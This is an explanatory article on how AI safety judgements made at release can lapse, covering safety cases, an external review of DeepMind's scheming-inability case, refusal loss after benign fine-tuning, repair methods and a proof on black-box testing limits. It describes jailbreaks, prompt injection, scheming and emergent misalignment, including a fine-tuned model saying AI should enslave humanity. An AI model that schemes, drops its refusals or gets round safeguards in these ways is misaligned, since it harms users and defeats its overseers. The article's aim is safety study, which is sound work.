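# How an AI model judged safe at release can become unacceptable later

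## What a safety judgement at release covers

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff test the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and usually publish some account of the results. Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A developer who judges a model safe thinks serious harm is sufficiently unlikely, but has not shown that harm is impossible. The judgement also applies to a specific version of the model, on a specific date, with certain uses in mind. Afterwards the company updates the model, customers connect it to new software, and attackers learn how to exploit it. The model can therefore become unacceptable even if nobody made a mistake at release.

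### What the developer tests

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Most users only use a model as part of a deployed system, which also includes its instructions, tools, filters and serving software. A customer-service assistant and a coding agent can run on identical weights and carry very different risks, because only the coding agent can execute programs. It does so through a scaffold, software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts so that it can carry out long tasks.

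Safeguards are any controls against harm. Some are built into the model's weights, as when the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Others are added around the model, such as classifiers (smaller models that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful), limits on who may open an account, and monitoring by staff. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, points out that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components of the real deployment. Testing the model alone therefore can't fully establish whether the deployed system is safe.

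*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes automating safety records. Every safety claim includes the test conditions and a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact file that the testers used. If someone changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. In Zhao's example, a robustness score of 0.85 applies to one image classifier, on one dataset, under one attack of fixed strength.

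Testers of language models often start by measuring the refusal rate, the share of a set of harmful requests that the model declines. Red teams, whose job is to attack the system, then look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its safeguards. If the system reads outside material, they can also try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or an email for the model to follow.

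The result of a safety test depends on how hard the testers look for failures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the make-up of the red team, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the things that change the result. An earlier update of the same survey, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reports that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, which they probably aren't quite, attackers would succeed just under 7% of the time in a test that allowed one attempt and about 97% of the time in a test that allowed fifty.

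The judgement also depends on what kind of attacker is assumed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than 30,000 dollars. A system that holds against that person may not hold against a funded team of specialists. Assumptions about access matter at least as much. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, the attacker can leave out the developer's classifiers and account bans. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can also undo the trained refusals. A system's attack surface is all the points at which someone can influence it or make it cause harm. Tests at release can cover only the part of this surface that exists by then and that the testers thought of.

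### Safety cases and two kinds of argument

A developer can write the judgement down as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The format comes from older industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its sample objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope states the conditions under which the rest of the case holds, so it is the part to read first when something has changed.

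*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that a model is safe into types, two of which matter most here. An inability argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm: "This model cannot help a novice make a working nerve agent, even with every safeguard off." A safeguard argument (a "control argument" in the paper) is that safeguards keep a capable model from causing harm: "This model could help a novice make a nerve agent, but its refusals, classifiers and account bans keep novices from getting that help."

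To build an inability argument, testers list the ways someone could cause the harm with the model's help. They then design proxy tasks that any model able to help in those ways should manage, and show that this model fails them even after fine-tuning meant to make it succeed. The argument also requires that the model keep failing as people modify it during the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers. Extending the window calls for reassessment. A safeguard argument also requires that the safeguards stay in place and that attackers do not get much better at evading them.

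*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that both kinds of argument will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, since both require capability to stay below some threshold. The paper is about models that might manipulate people to pursue their own aims. Its reasoning applies less directly to misuse by outsiders, where a safeguard argument depends on the attackers' capabilities as well as the model's.

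Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the AI literature treats a safety case as a justification that the developer produces at deployment. In safety engineering, the case runs from the start of development to decommissioning. An aircraft is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are one step among many. At its worst, they say, a safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. The criticism applies less to some of this work than to the rest. In the 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer keeps testing its safeguards by attacking them for as long as the system is in use.

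### Why a sound judgement can expire

The argument that later change can make a released model unacceptable has five steps.

1. A safety judgement depends on conditions: these weights, this deployed system, these uses, these safeguards, these attackers. This is a matter of logic, given what a safety case is.
2. Changes after release alter some of those conditions. This needs evidence, and the evidence has to show that a change reached a condition that mattered.
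3. More capability raises the harm that a single failure can do. This needs evidence for each kind of harm. A model that gets better at translating poetry has not become a more dangerous chemist.
4. New tasks and tools add points of attack. A new input is a new point of attack by definition, but whether attackers can get anything out of it needs evidence.
5. So safeguards that sufficed at release may no longer suffice. This follows from the other steps, though only because of the word "may".

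According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots and other AI systems with bodies, a safety claim "can lapse without an obvious failure" after events such as fine-tuning, software updates, new tools, new users and newly discovered hazards. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), about models that operate ordinary computer programs, adds changes outside the model, such as redesigned screens and new permission prompts. The robotics paper allows that minor changes may need only targeted tests, and neither paper supports the view that every change voids the judgement.

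Developers also improve their safeguards, which the five steps leave out. For instance, the 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* records falling success rates for prompt injection. Whether a given system becomes more or less dangerous therefore depends on how large these improvements are compared with the changes described in the five steps.

### An example with numbers

Suppose people make 100,000 harmful attempts a month against a system, its safeguards stop 99.9% of them, and each success does one unit of harm. Later the attempts double, the safeguards stop only 99%, and a new tool makes each success ten times as harmful.

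| | At release | Later | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per month | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2-fold |
| Share that succeed | 0.1% | 1% | 10-fold |
| Harm per success | 1 unit | 10 units | 10-fold |
| Total harm per month | 100 units | 20,000 units | 200-fold |

No factor grew more than tenfold, but the total grew 200-fold. The second row is the easiest to underrate. Ten times as many attempts get through per thousand when the safeguards fall from 99.9% to 99%, though the two percentages look close. The numbers are invented, and improvements multiply in the same way. If attempts stayed unchanged, a developer who raised the safeguards to 99.99% could offset the tenfold rise in harm per success and return the total to 100 units.

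Clymer and colleagues use the same multiplication in their 2025 risk model, with a more realistic account of what safeguards do. They write expected yearly harm as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of serious attempts a year and $D$ is the damage per success. The integral is the average chance of success: $p(t)$ is the chance for someone who invests time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how attackers are spread over the possible amounts of time. Safeguards work by costing time. If an attacker needs $r$ answers and can get $Q$ of them per day from an unguarded model, the work takes $r/Q$ days. With safeguards it takes $r/Q + E(r)$, where $E(r)$ is the time spent on getting past them, and some attackers run out of patience first.

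A universal jailbreak, one that works on any question, brings $E(r)$ close to zero for everyone who has it. In the invented example above, it would let all 100,000 original attempts through, a thousandfold rise from a single factor. Clymer and colleagues simulated such an event and found that risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a developer who could respond within one month would have acted in time. They describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The three-month delay also depends on their choice of a harm that takes an attacker at least two weeks of work.

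### Three ways a judgement fails

A safety judgement may have been wrong from the start. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A developer who relied on refusals without trying this misjudged the model at release.

If someone has changed the system's weights, tools or filters since it was tested, the test results describe a version that is no longer in use.

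A model judged safe at release can become unacceptable without changing, because there are more attackers, better methods of attack or uses that nobody planned for. Some of this is predictable, because far more people can search for weaknesses after release than before it, and they share what they find.

The first case calls for better tests, the second for fresh tests after each relevant change, and the third for continued monitoring. The cases are hard to tell apart because the distinction depends heavily on what the developer claimed. A jailbreak that a stranger publishes three weeks after release was already possible on release day. If the developer had claimed that no such jailbreak existed, the claim was false at release. If the claim was that a novice would not find one within a hundred hours, it may have been true until the stranger published the method. A developer with a vaguely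 worded safety case can attribute almost any failure to changes in the world after release.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, a working grasp of what it is and where it is running) to do such harm, so a model lacking either ability could not do it. It then used tests on proxy tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

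*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety case using methods from safety engineering. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They set out to show that the system was not safe, to offset the developer's bias towards showing that it was. They praised the safety case's clear structure and thoughtful tests, and the decision to publish them.

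The reviewers first had difficulty working out what the case was about, because DeepMind had not specified whether "the model" meant the weights alone or the weights with a scaffold, memory, tools and filters. They drew up their own plan of a realistic deployment inside the company, with eleven components, from the person who sets the task to the gateway through which the model runs code. DeepMind's tests had covered only one, the language model itself. The untested components matter for an inability argument because stored memory and instructions can give the model knowledge of its surroundings that it lacked in the test.

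The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm takes exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and caused losses of over 460 million dollars. In both cases, access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the damage. The point is fair but limited, because both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind was comparing a scheming model with a human saboteur. The Knight Capital loss also falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is one billion dollars.

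Barrett and colleagues found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed. The results only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked them in deployment, where better tools might bring out more. They concluded that the argument fell short of showing the model was safe by the standard they would apply to a release decision, though they did not find that it was dangerous. They attributed the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind, and could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on release or had meant it as research.

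The case also covered "immediate successors" within four months, but set no measurable condition for when it would lapse. The reviewers objected that DeepMind would spend those months improving its models' planning, creativity and grasp of context, which make a model more useful but also underlie stealth and situational awareness. They want a safety case to specify the model version, setting and capability level beyond which it no longer holds, and the events that should trigger a new assessment even if no law requires one. Otherwise, they write, it "degrades silently as the system and its environment evolve".

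Buhl and colleagues had already sketched a possible version of such a condition. Their sample case allows in advance for a year of better scaffolds and prompting, and for further training that uses about a tenth of the computing power used in the original training. Once those margins are used up, the developer must prepare a new case. The weak point is that somebody has to estimate at release how much a year of better scaffolds will add.

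## Fine-tuning a safe model for medicine, law or customer service

When a hospital, law firm or travel company fine-tunes a model, it changes the model's weights, usually by training on harmless data such as patient consultations, contracts or questions about hotel bookings. The fine-tuned model often stops refusing harmful requests that the original refused, even though nothing in this data teaches it to help with a crime.

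In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a leading model of the time on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, and found that it then complied with harmful requests more often. According to *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of open-weight models.

### How far refusals fall

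In a controlled comparison, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion weights on up to five kinds of harmless data each, which gave 16 combinations of model and data. They made one pass through the data using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular, low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The table shows each model's average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests, and the change in percentage points after training.

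| Model | Before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals of harmful requests fell in 15 of the 16 fine-tuned models. Each figure comes from a single run, so the drop of 0.3 points is not evidence of a real change, and the maths results are only slightly better evidence. But in 11 of the 16 models, the refusal rate fell by more than 15 percentage points. Training on code cut the smaller Llama model's refusal rate from 78% to 14% but left Qwen's unchanged, a difference nobody could have predicted from the training data alone.

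In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about how to make illegal drugs. The training brought no measurable gain in medical knowledge, as the model's score on medical exam questions went from 52.5% to 50.6%.

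Fine-tuning for customer service also weakened refusals. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained chat models of up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support. The models gave a strong refusal to 42.6% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, another standard set, before training, and to less than 10% afterwards. Models did worst when the training messages still contained customers' personal data, and more than a tenth of the time they gave a harmful answer that also leaked such data. Choudhari and Singh therefore call removing personal data a safety measure as well as a legal duty. However, even the original refusal rate was too low for a careful developer to have based a safeguard argument on it.

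In the widest survey, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal fine-tunes, and controlled fine-tunes of open models alongside their originals. They used general safety tests and tests specific to each field. Scores changed a lot but in no consistent direction, and a model often improved on one test while getting worse on another. Khan and colleagues conclude that an assessment of the original model, which current governance mostly relies on, does not carry over to its fine-tunes.

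Most of the controlled evidence concerns models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Companies fine-tune models of this size because they are cheap to train and run, but the results are weaker evidence about the largest models.

### Losses that a general safety test misses

A company that re-tests its fine-tuned model can still miss the damage if it tests only general harmful requests. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to advise on credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On requests that invited unfair lending, the refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The model already handled these requests badly before fine-tuning. The lending test was also probably small, since its percentages all fit a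 set of 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none, and biased answers rose from 16 to 23, which is better evidence of a real change.

Fine-tuning can also weaken privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes models that kept their good scores on standard safety and capability tests after fine-tuning on harmless data, but no longer followed norms about what information may be shared with whom. A model trained on emotional-support conversations stopped respecting personal boundaries in unrelated contexts. Training a model to be proactively helpful, which many companies want from an assistant, had the same effect.

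Safety tests can also miss the effects of language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless prompts and answers with the help of an AI model and translated them into eight languages. They used the nine versions to fine-tune six small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They tested 357 models, including repeats, variations and the original models. Native speakers checked translations of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, and the researchers then gave the requests to each model in English and in the language of its fine-tuning.

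After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training in English barely changed its behaviour in English, and training in other languages mostly made it comply less in English. A company that tested its Portuguese assistant in English could therefore have concluded that the model had become safer. The fourfold figure is the extreme case, and the ratios look large because models usually complied less in other languages than in English before training. But some absolute rises were also large. Gemma-3-1B went from complying with 17.7% of harmful Portuguese requests to 60.3%, or to 42.5% with a gentler training setting.

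Changes in general ability did not predict whether a model would comply with more harmful requests. Compliance rose in some models as their scores on a general knowledge test rose, and in others as those scores fell.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

The usual explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the model's weights, and training for another task overwrites that part. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a carefully chosen 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour. Removing a similar share elsewhere left the model's abilities intact.

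A small target ought to be hard to hit by accident. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, Springer and colleagues write the loss of safe behaviour as

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's answers react to a change in each direction. Only a few directions matter much. If $d$ directions out of $n$ are sensitive and an update points in a random direction, about $d/n$ of its squared length falls in the sensitive ones. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in eight million.

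But training does not move the weights at random. Springer and colleagues prove that an update that starts out clear of the sensitive directions can bend into them, because the slope that training follows changes as the weights move. Under their conditions, the movement into the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of the training time $t$, and the loss grows with the square of that movement. Early in training, the loss therefore grows at least as fast as $t^4$. At exactly that rate, twice the training would do sixteen times the damage. The result depends on these conditions, one of which is that the new task is linked to the sensitive directions through this bending. Whether a particular set of medical records has such a link has to be measured.

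In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request and has lost only the link between recognising it and refusing. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for a version with extra safety training rose from 0% to 85.7%. They examined another safety-trained version layer by layer and found that the signal for refusal still grew as before, but a signal for compliance now outweighed it.

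The best evidence for their account is that refusal is easy to restore. Ten safety examples returned the rate of unsafe answers to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Just starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%. Ten examples can hardly teach a model what is harmful, so that knowledge was presumably still there. Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, and recovered 96.9% of the lean towards refusal. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's state almost determines the next word anyway. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning also suppressed refusal in models that take sound as input, but left their detection of harm intact.

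The most dramatic results came when Guo and colleagues updated all the weights and went through the data five times. After 5,000 examples, Llama's score on a four-option exam of general knowledge had dropped from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to guessing, and no company would deploy that model. The results with LoRA are more relevant to a business because the exam score held at 65.3% after 5,000 examples. The rate of unsafe answers was 2.4% after 100 examples, lower than before training, but rose to a worrying 44.8% after 5,000.

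Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. Earlier studies attributed the problem to a few outliers in the training data, whose effect on the weights conflicts directly with safety. But when Guo and colleagues used one published method to pick the 100 least conflicting examples, models fine-tuned on them still gave unsafe answers 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 63% to 83% for randomly picked examples.

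Researchers also dispute whether safety is confined to a distinct part of the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found that linear methods cannot separate the changes that make a model safer from those that make it more capable. If so, a repair that restores only the "safety part" of a model rests on a false premise. The multilingual results also don't fit the simple explanation that fine-tuning overwrites safety training. In five of the six models that Hawkins and colleagues studied, training in English shifted the internal separation between harmful and harmless requests the most, yet often changed compliance the least. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts came with the largest rises in compliance.

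### When the training data is bad

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. They then asked the model eight selected open questions on subjects far from code. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none on the same questions.

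Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the insecure code when the request explained that it was for a security class. So the security holes alone did not cause the effect. It seems to have mattered that the answers harmed users who had not asked for insecure code. The result is also a different kind of failure from a loss of refusals, because this model produced harmful content in reply to innocent questions.

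Training on harmful medical advice can have a similar effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models were trained on data containing anywhere from 0% to 100% subtly harmful advice. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and it shifted them far more than correct advice did. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its records therefore has a reason to check them for bad advice as well as personal data. The paper is mainly about measuring such shifts, though. Unless testers know how much their results vary on an unchanged model, they can't tell whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% reflects a change in the model.

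Fine-tuning on ordinary business data seems to cause failures that look more like incompetence than malice. Choudhari and Singh asked their booking-support models philosophical questions from the emergent-misalignment research. The models often turned the answer back to bookings, and those trained on personal data leaked customers' details where they were irrelevant.

### Fine-tunes that come out safer

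Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always make a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on five datasets. They went through the data five times because a company would normally train until the model is good at its job. After each pass, they asked the models 1,840 harmful questions. The share of harmful answers generally rose over the first two passes and then fell. By the end, it was about the same as before training for both models with 8 billion weights. Qwen3-4B had become safer. It gave harmful answers 27.0% of the time before training, and the version that was best at maths did so 8.5% of the time. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, got worse on average.

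This casts some doubt on the larger losses. Seth and colleagues stopped after one pass, and Hawkins and colleagues focused on their one-pass models because those showed the strongest effects, so both teams may have measured safety near its lowest point. But that can't fully explain the losses, because Guo and colleagues also made five passes and their LoRA models still became much less safe with 5,000 examples.

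Some of the disagreement comes from the automated judges that score the answers. Training on multiple-choice science questions made Qwen3-4B useless outside that task, because it replied to almost everything with a single letter. It might answer "C" to a request for help with a crime. The judge, a classifier called Llama Guard, marked many such replies as unsafe although they were harmless, so the model's share of harmful answers appeared to jump to 48.7%.

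Fine-tuning can also make a model seem safer by damaging it. After training in Hindi, Qwen3-0.6B complied with 36.5% of harmful requests in English, down from 83.2%. But Hawkins and colleagues found that it also complied with fewer harmless requests, and they suspect that the model was deteriorating overall.

A model can respond safely to a dangerous question without refusing, for example by explaining the risks. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models complied with harmful requests more often than they gave harmful answers, so studies that count only refusals, such as the one by Seth and colleagues, may overstate the harm.

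Even tests meant to measure the same thing can give conflicting results. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of questions from another benchmark, BeaverTails. In Seth and colleagues' comparison, the medical version of the same model refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in a similar set, AdvBench. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) showed that results can shift substantially with small changes to the test, such as to the amount of randomness in the model's answers.

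Public fine-tunes show the same spread. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B with the official chat version and found that their safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average, though one scored 6.2 points higher. The eight include the base model the chat version was built from and a model whose makers deliberately removed its refusals, so they don't represent ordinary business models. Without the base model, the average loss is about 3.1 points. In a smaller group of Qwen models, safety did not fall on average.

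The counter-evidence undermines the claim that fine-tuning always makes a model less safe. But the developer's original test results still don't predict whether fine-tuning will make a model more or less safe, or by how much. The fine-tuned model therefore needs new tests, although no test of a model's answers can guarantee that it will stay safe after another update.

### Ways to repair a fine-tuned model

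Researchers have proposed more than thirty repair methods, which Seth and colleagues sort into four types.

| Type | How it works | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patching | Adds the difference between a safety-trained model and its original to the fine-tuned weights | The fine-tuned model and two reference models; takes seconds |
| Constrained training | Repeats the fine-tuning with an added pull towards safe behaviour | The training data; takes hours |
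| Unlearning | Trains the fine-tuned model against examples of harmful content | One set of examples to forget and one to retain |
| Steering | Leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's internal signals as it answers | Control over the software that runs the model |

A company's access limits its choice. If it downloaded someone else's fine-tuned model and never saw the training data, it cannot repeat the training.

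The worst-hit model in the 16 comparisons was the Llama whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 78.1% to 13.6% after training on code. The rate was 68.0% with patching, 89.0% with constrained training and 99.1% with unlearning. A rate above the original 78.1% is not clearly better, because a model that refuses everything, including harmless requests, scores 100%. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a high refusal rate as proof of safety.

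Patches need careful adjustment. At full strength, one simple patch left the clinical assistant refusing 13.5% of harmful requests and scoring 20.7% on the medical exam. Both results were far worse than those of the damaged model the patch was meant to fix. A more selective patch, which adjusts the model layer by layer, took 4.3 seconds and raised the HarmBench refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%. This reversed about half of the drop in refusals without lowering the exam score.

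The credit-risk model shows that a general test can overstate how well a repair worked. After patching and steering, the model refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning. But it refused only 8.3% of unfair-lending requests, the same as before fine-tuning, and 83.3% of its answers still relied on a protected attribute, compared with 66.7% originally.

Han and Takahashi tried to use one repair for many models. They extract a safety signal once from the official chat model, turn it into a small add-on, and attach it to any model fine-tuned from the same original. The add-on raised the safety scores of the Llama-based models by 8.5 points on average, more than the 4.9 points they had lost. The Qwen-based models more often became less useful as they became safer.

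Other methods act earlier. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) presents a way to choose training data to limit side effects outside the task. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a training method that preserves the internal structure behind refusals. In its tests, ordinary LoRA training on maths problems weakened refusals substantially, whereas Seth and colleagues found only small losses from maths training. Models trained with RefusalGuard kept most of their safety and achieved competitive maths scores.

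Methods that protect a fine-tuned model's safety can make it less capable. SafeLoRA, a popular method, adjusts the LoRA add-on after training to align it with the direction of the original safety training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it made both of their Llama models safer but worse at their tasks. On science questions, the safest version of the larger model scored 67.7%, compared with 74.1% with plain LoRA. On Qwen3-8B, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy on the same questions and also made the model less safe.

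### Protective methods that did worse than none

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares ways to keep a model safe when it is fine-tuned on harmless medical and financial data. Before fine-tuning, 4.5% of harmful requests succeeded, and the table shows the share afterwards.

| Method | Medicine | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 14% | 81% |
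| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| The paper's own method | 4.0% | 2.0% |

With Vaccine, nearly every harmful request to the medical model succeeded, seven times as many as with no protection. EWC was the only existing method that did better than no protection in both medicine and finance, and in finance it was only barely better.

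The paper attributes the failures to a mismatch between the methods and the data. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during training to make them robust. When the data contains no harmful examples, the disturbance pushes the representations towards harmful behaviour. SAP relies on a probe trained to detect harmful examples. The probe never reacts to harmless data, so the adjustments it is supposed to guide go in arbitrary directions. Clean medical records contain no harmful examples either, so a company that fine-tunes on them could be badly misled by a method's good record against malicious data. The paper's own method did far better, but methods usually perform best in the papers that introduce them.

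Seth and colleagues raised a legal model's refusal rate from 51.9% to 93.6% with what they label "SafeGrad/Vaccine". The label joins two methods, so the two papers may not have tested the same procedure, and their training data differed. Seth and colleagues also found that seven other kinds of constrained training were barely better than no protection and did not transfer from one model family to another. A company that wants to use any of these methods should also fine-tune a version without protection and run both versions through the same tests. That comparison would have revealed Vaccine's 99% figure before any patient used the model.

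## A proof that testing a model's answers cannot guarantee safety after an update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of testing a model's answers can guarantee it will be safe after an update. Two models can give the same answer to every possible question even though only one of them would stay safe after a harmless training step. Testing the original model's answers very thoroughly therefore doesn't remove the need for new safety tests after fine-tuning.

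The proof concerns black-box testing, in which testers send the model questions and read its answers without looking at its weights. Refusal rates and most red-teaming results come from such tests.

### Alignment before and after an update

Let $f_\theta$ be a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\mathcal{O}$ be a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question $x$ and an answer $y$ that the model must not give to it. The list might pair a question about bomb-making with every possible set of usable instructions. Bakman and colleagues call the model aligned if

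$$f_\theta(x)\neq y\quad\text{for every }(x,y)\in\mathcal{O}.$$

An update is one training step on a dataset $\mathcal{V}$. Training calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the error $\mathcal{L}$ grows fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way by a step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta^{+}=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{V}).$$

The model is robustly aligned for $\mathcal{V}$ if it remains aligned after this step, whatever the step size. The proof works for any step size the trainer picks, so it does not rely on huge steps, which would ruin any model and make the definition seem too strict. The definition is lenient in another way, because it requires a model to remain aligned after only one step, and fine-tuning usually takes hundreds.

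A model that is aligned before an update may not stay aligned after it, and no black-box test can certify that it will, even with unlimited questions. Under mild technical conditions, the theorem holds for any forbidden list and any update data, harmless or not.

### Same answers, different weights

For example, suppose a model computes a score for a harmful request and refuses if the score is below zero. The score is $-0.5 + b \times c$, where $b$ and $c$ are two of the model's weights. If $b = 0$, the score is $-0.5$ whatever $c$ is, so no test of the model's answers can distinguish $c = 0$ from $c = 10$.

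A customer now trains the model on a harmless example whose output contains the same term, $b \times c$. The step size is 0.01, and the error signal, which measures how strongly training pushes the output up, is 1. Training changes $b$ by the step size times the error signal times $c$. It changes $c$ by the step size times the error signal times $b$, which is zero because $b$ is zero.

| | If c = 0 | If c = 10 |
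| --- | --- | --- |
| Score before the step | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| b after the step | 0 | 0.1 |
| b × c after the step | 0 | 1 |
| Score after the step | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response to the harmful request | Refuses | Complies |

The change in the output depends on the square of $c$, because $c$ sets both how far $b$ moves and how much that movement affects the output. The output therefore moves by $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$. With a step ten times smaller, $c$ would have to be about 32 to have the same effect.

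Bakman and colleagues do the same with whole layers of a network. They write the last part of the network as a product of two matrices, $W_2W_1$, and insert an invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse:

$$(W_2A)(A^{-1}W_1)=W_2W_1.$$

The product is unchanged, just as 2 × 3 and 20 × 0.3 both make 6, so the model's answers are also unchanged. But training adjusts each factor by an amount that depends on the other. After one step of size $\eta$, the output for a forbidden question $x_0$ is

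$$f^{+}(x_0)=f(x_0)-\eta\,(\bar{x}^{\top}x_0)\,W_2SW_2^{\top}-\eta\,\bar{x}^{\top}W_1^{\top}S^{-1}W_1x_0+\kappa$$

where $S = AA^{\top}$, $\bar{x}$ is the sum of the training inputs weighted by their errors, and $\kappa$ is a small term that does not depend on $A$. Whoever builds the model can choose $A$ so that the two middle terms bring the output to any value, including the forbidden answer. This fails in special cases, for instance if the model already fits the training data perfectly, because then the step changes nothing.

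The formal proof covers a network that outputs a single number and is trained on squared error, where the update changes only the last two layers. Bakman and colleagues state that the construction extends to other measures of error. A second theorem extends the result to many forbidden answers at once, and their number can grow in proportion to the width of the hidden layer. The result holds because a large network has spare capacity, meaning that many different arrangements of its weights produce the same answers.

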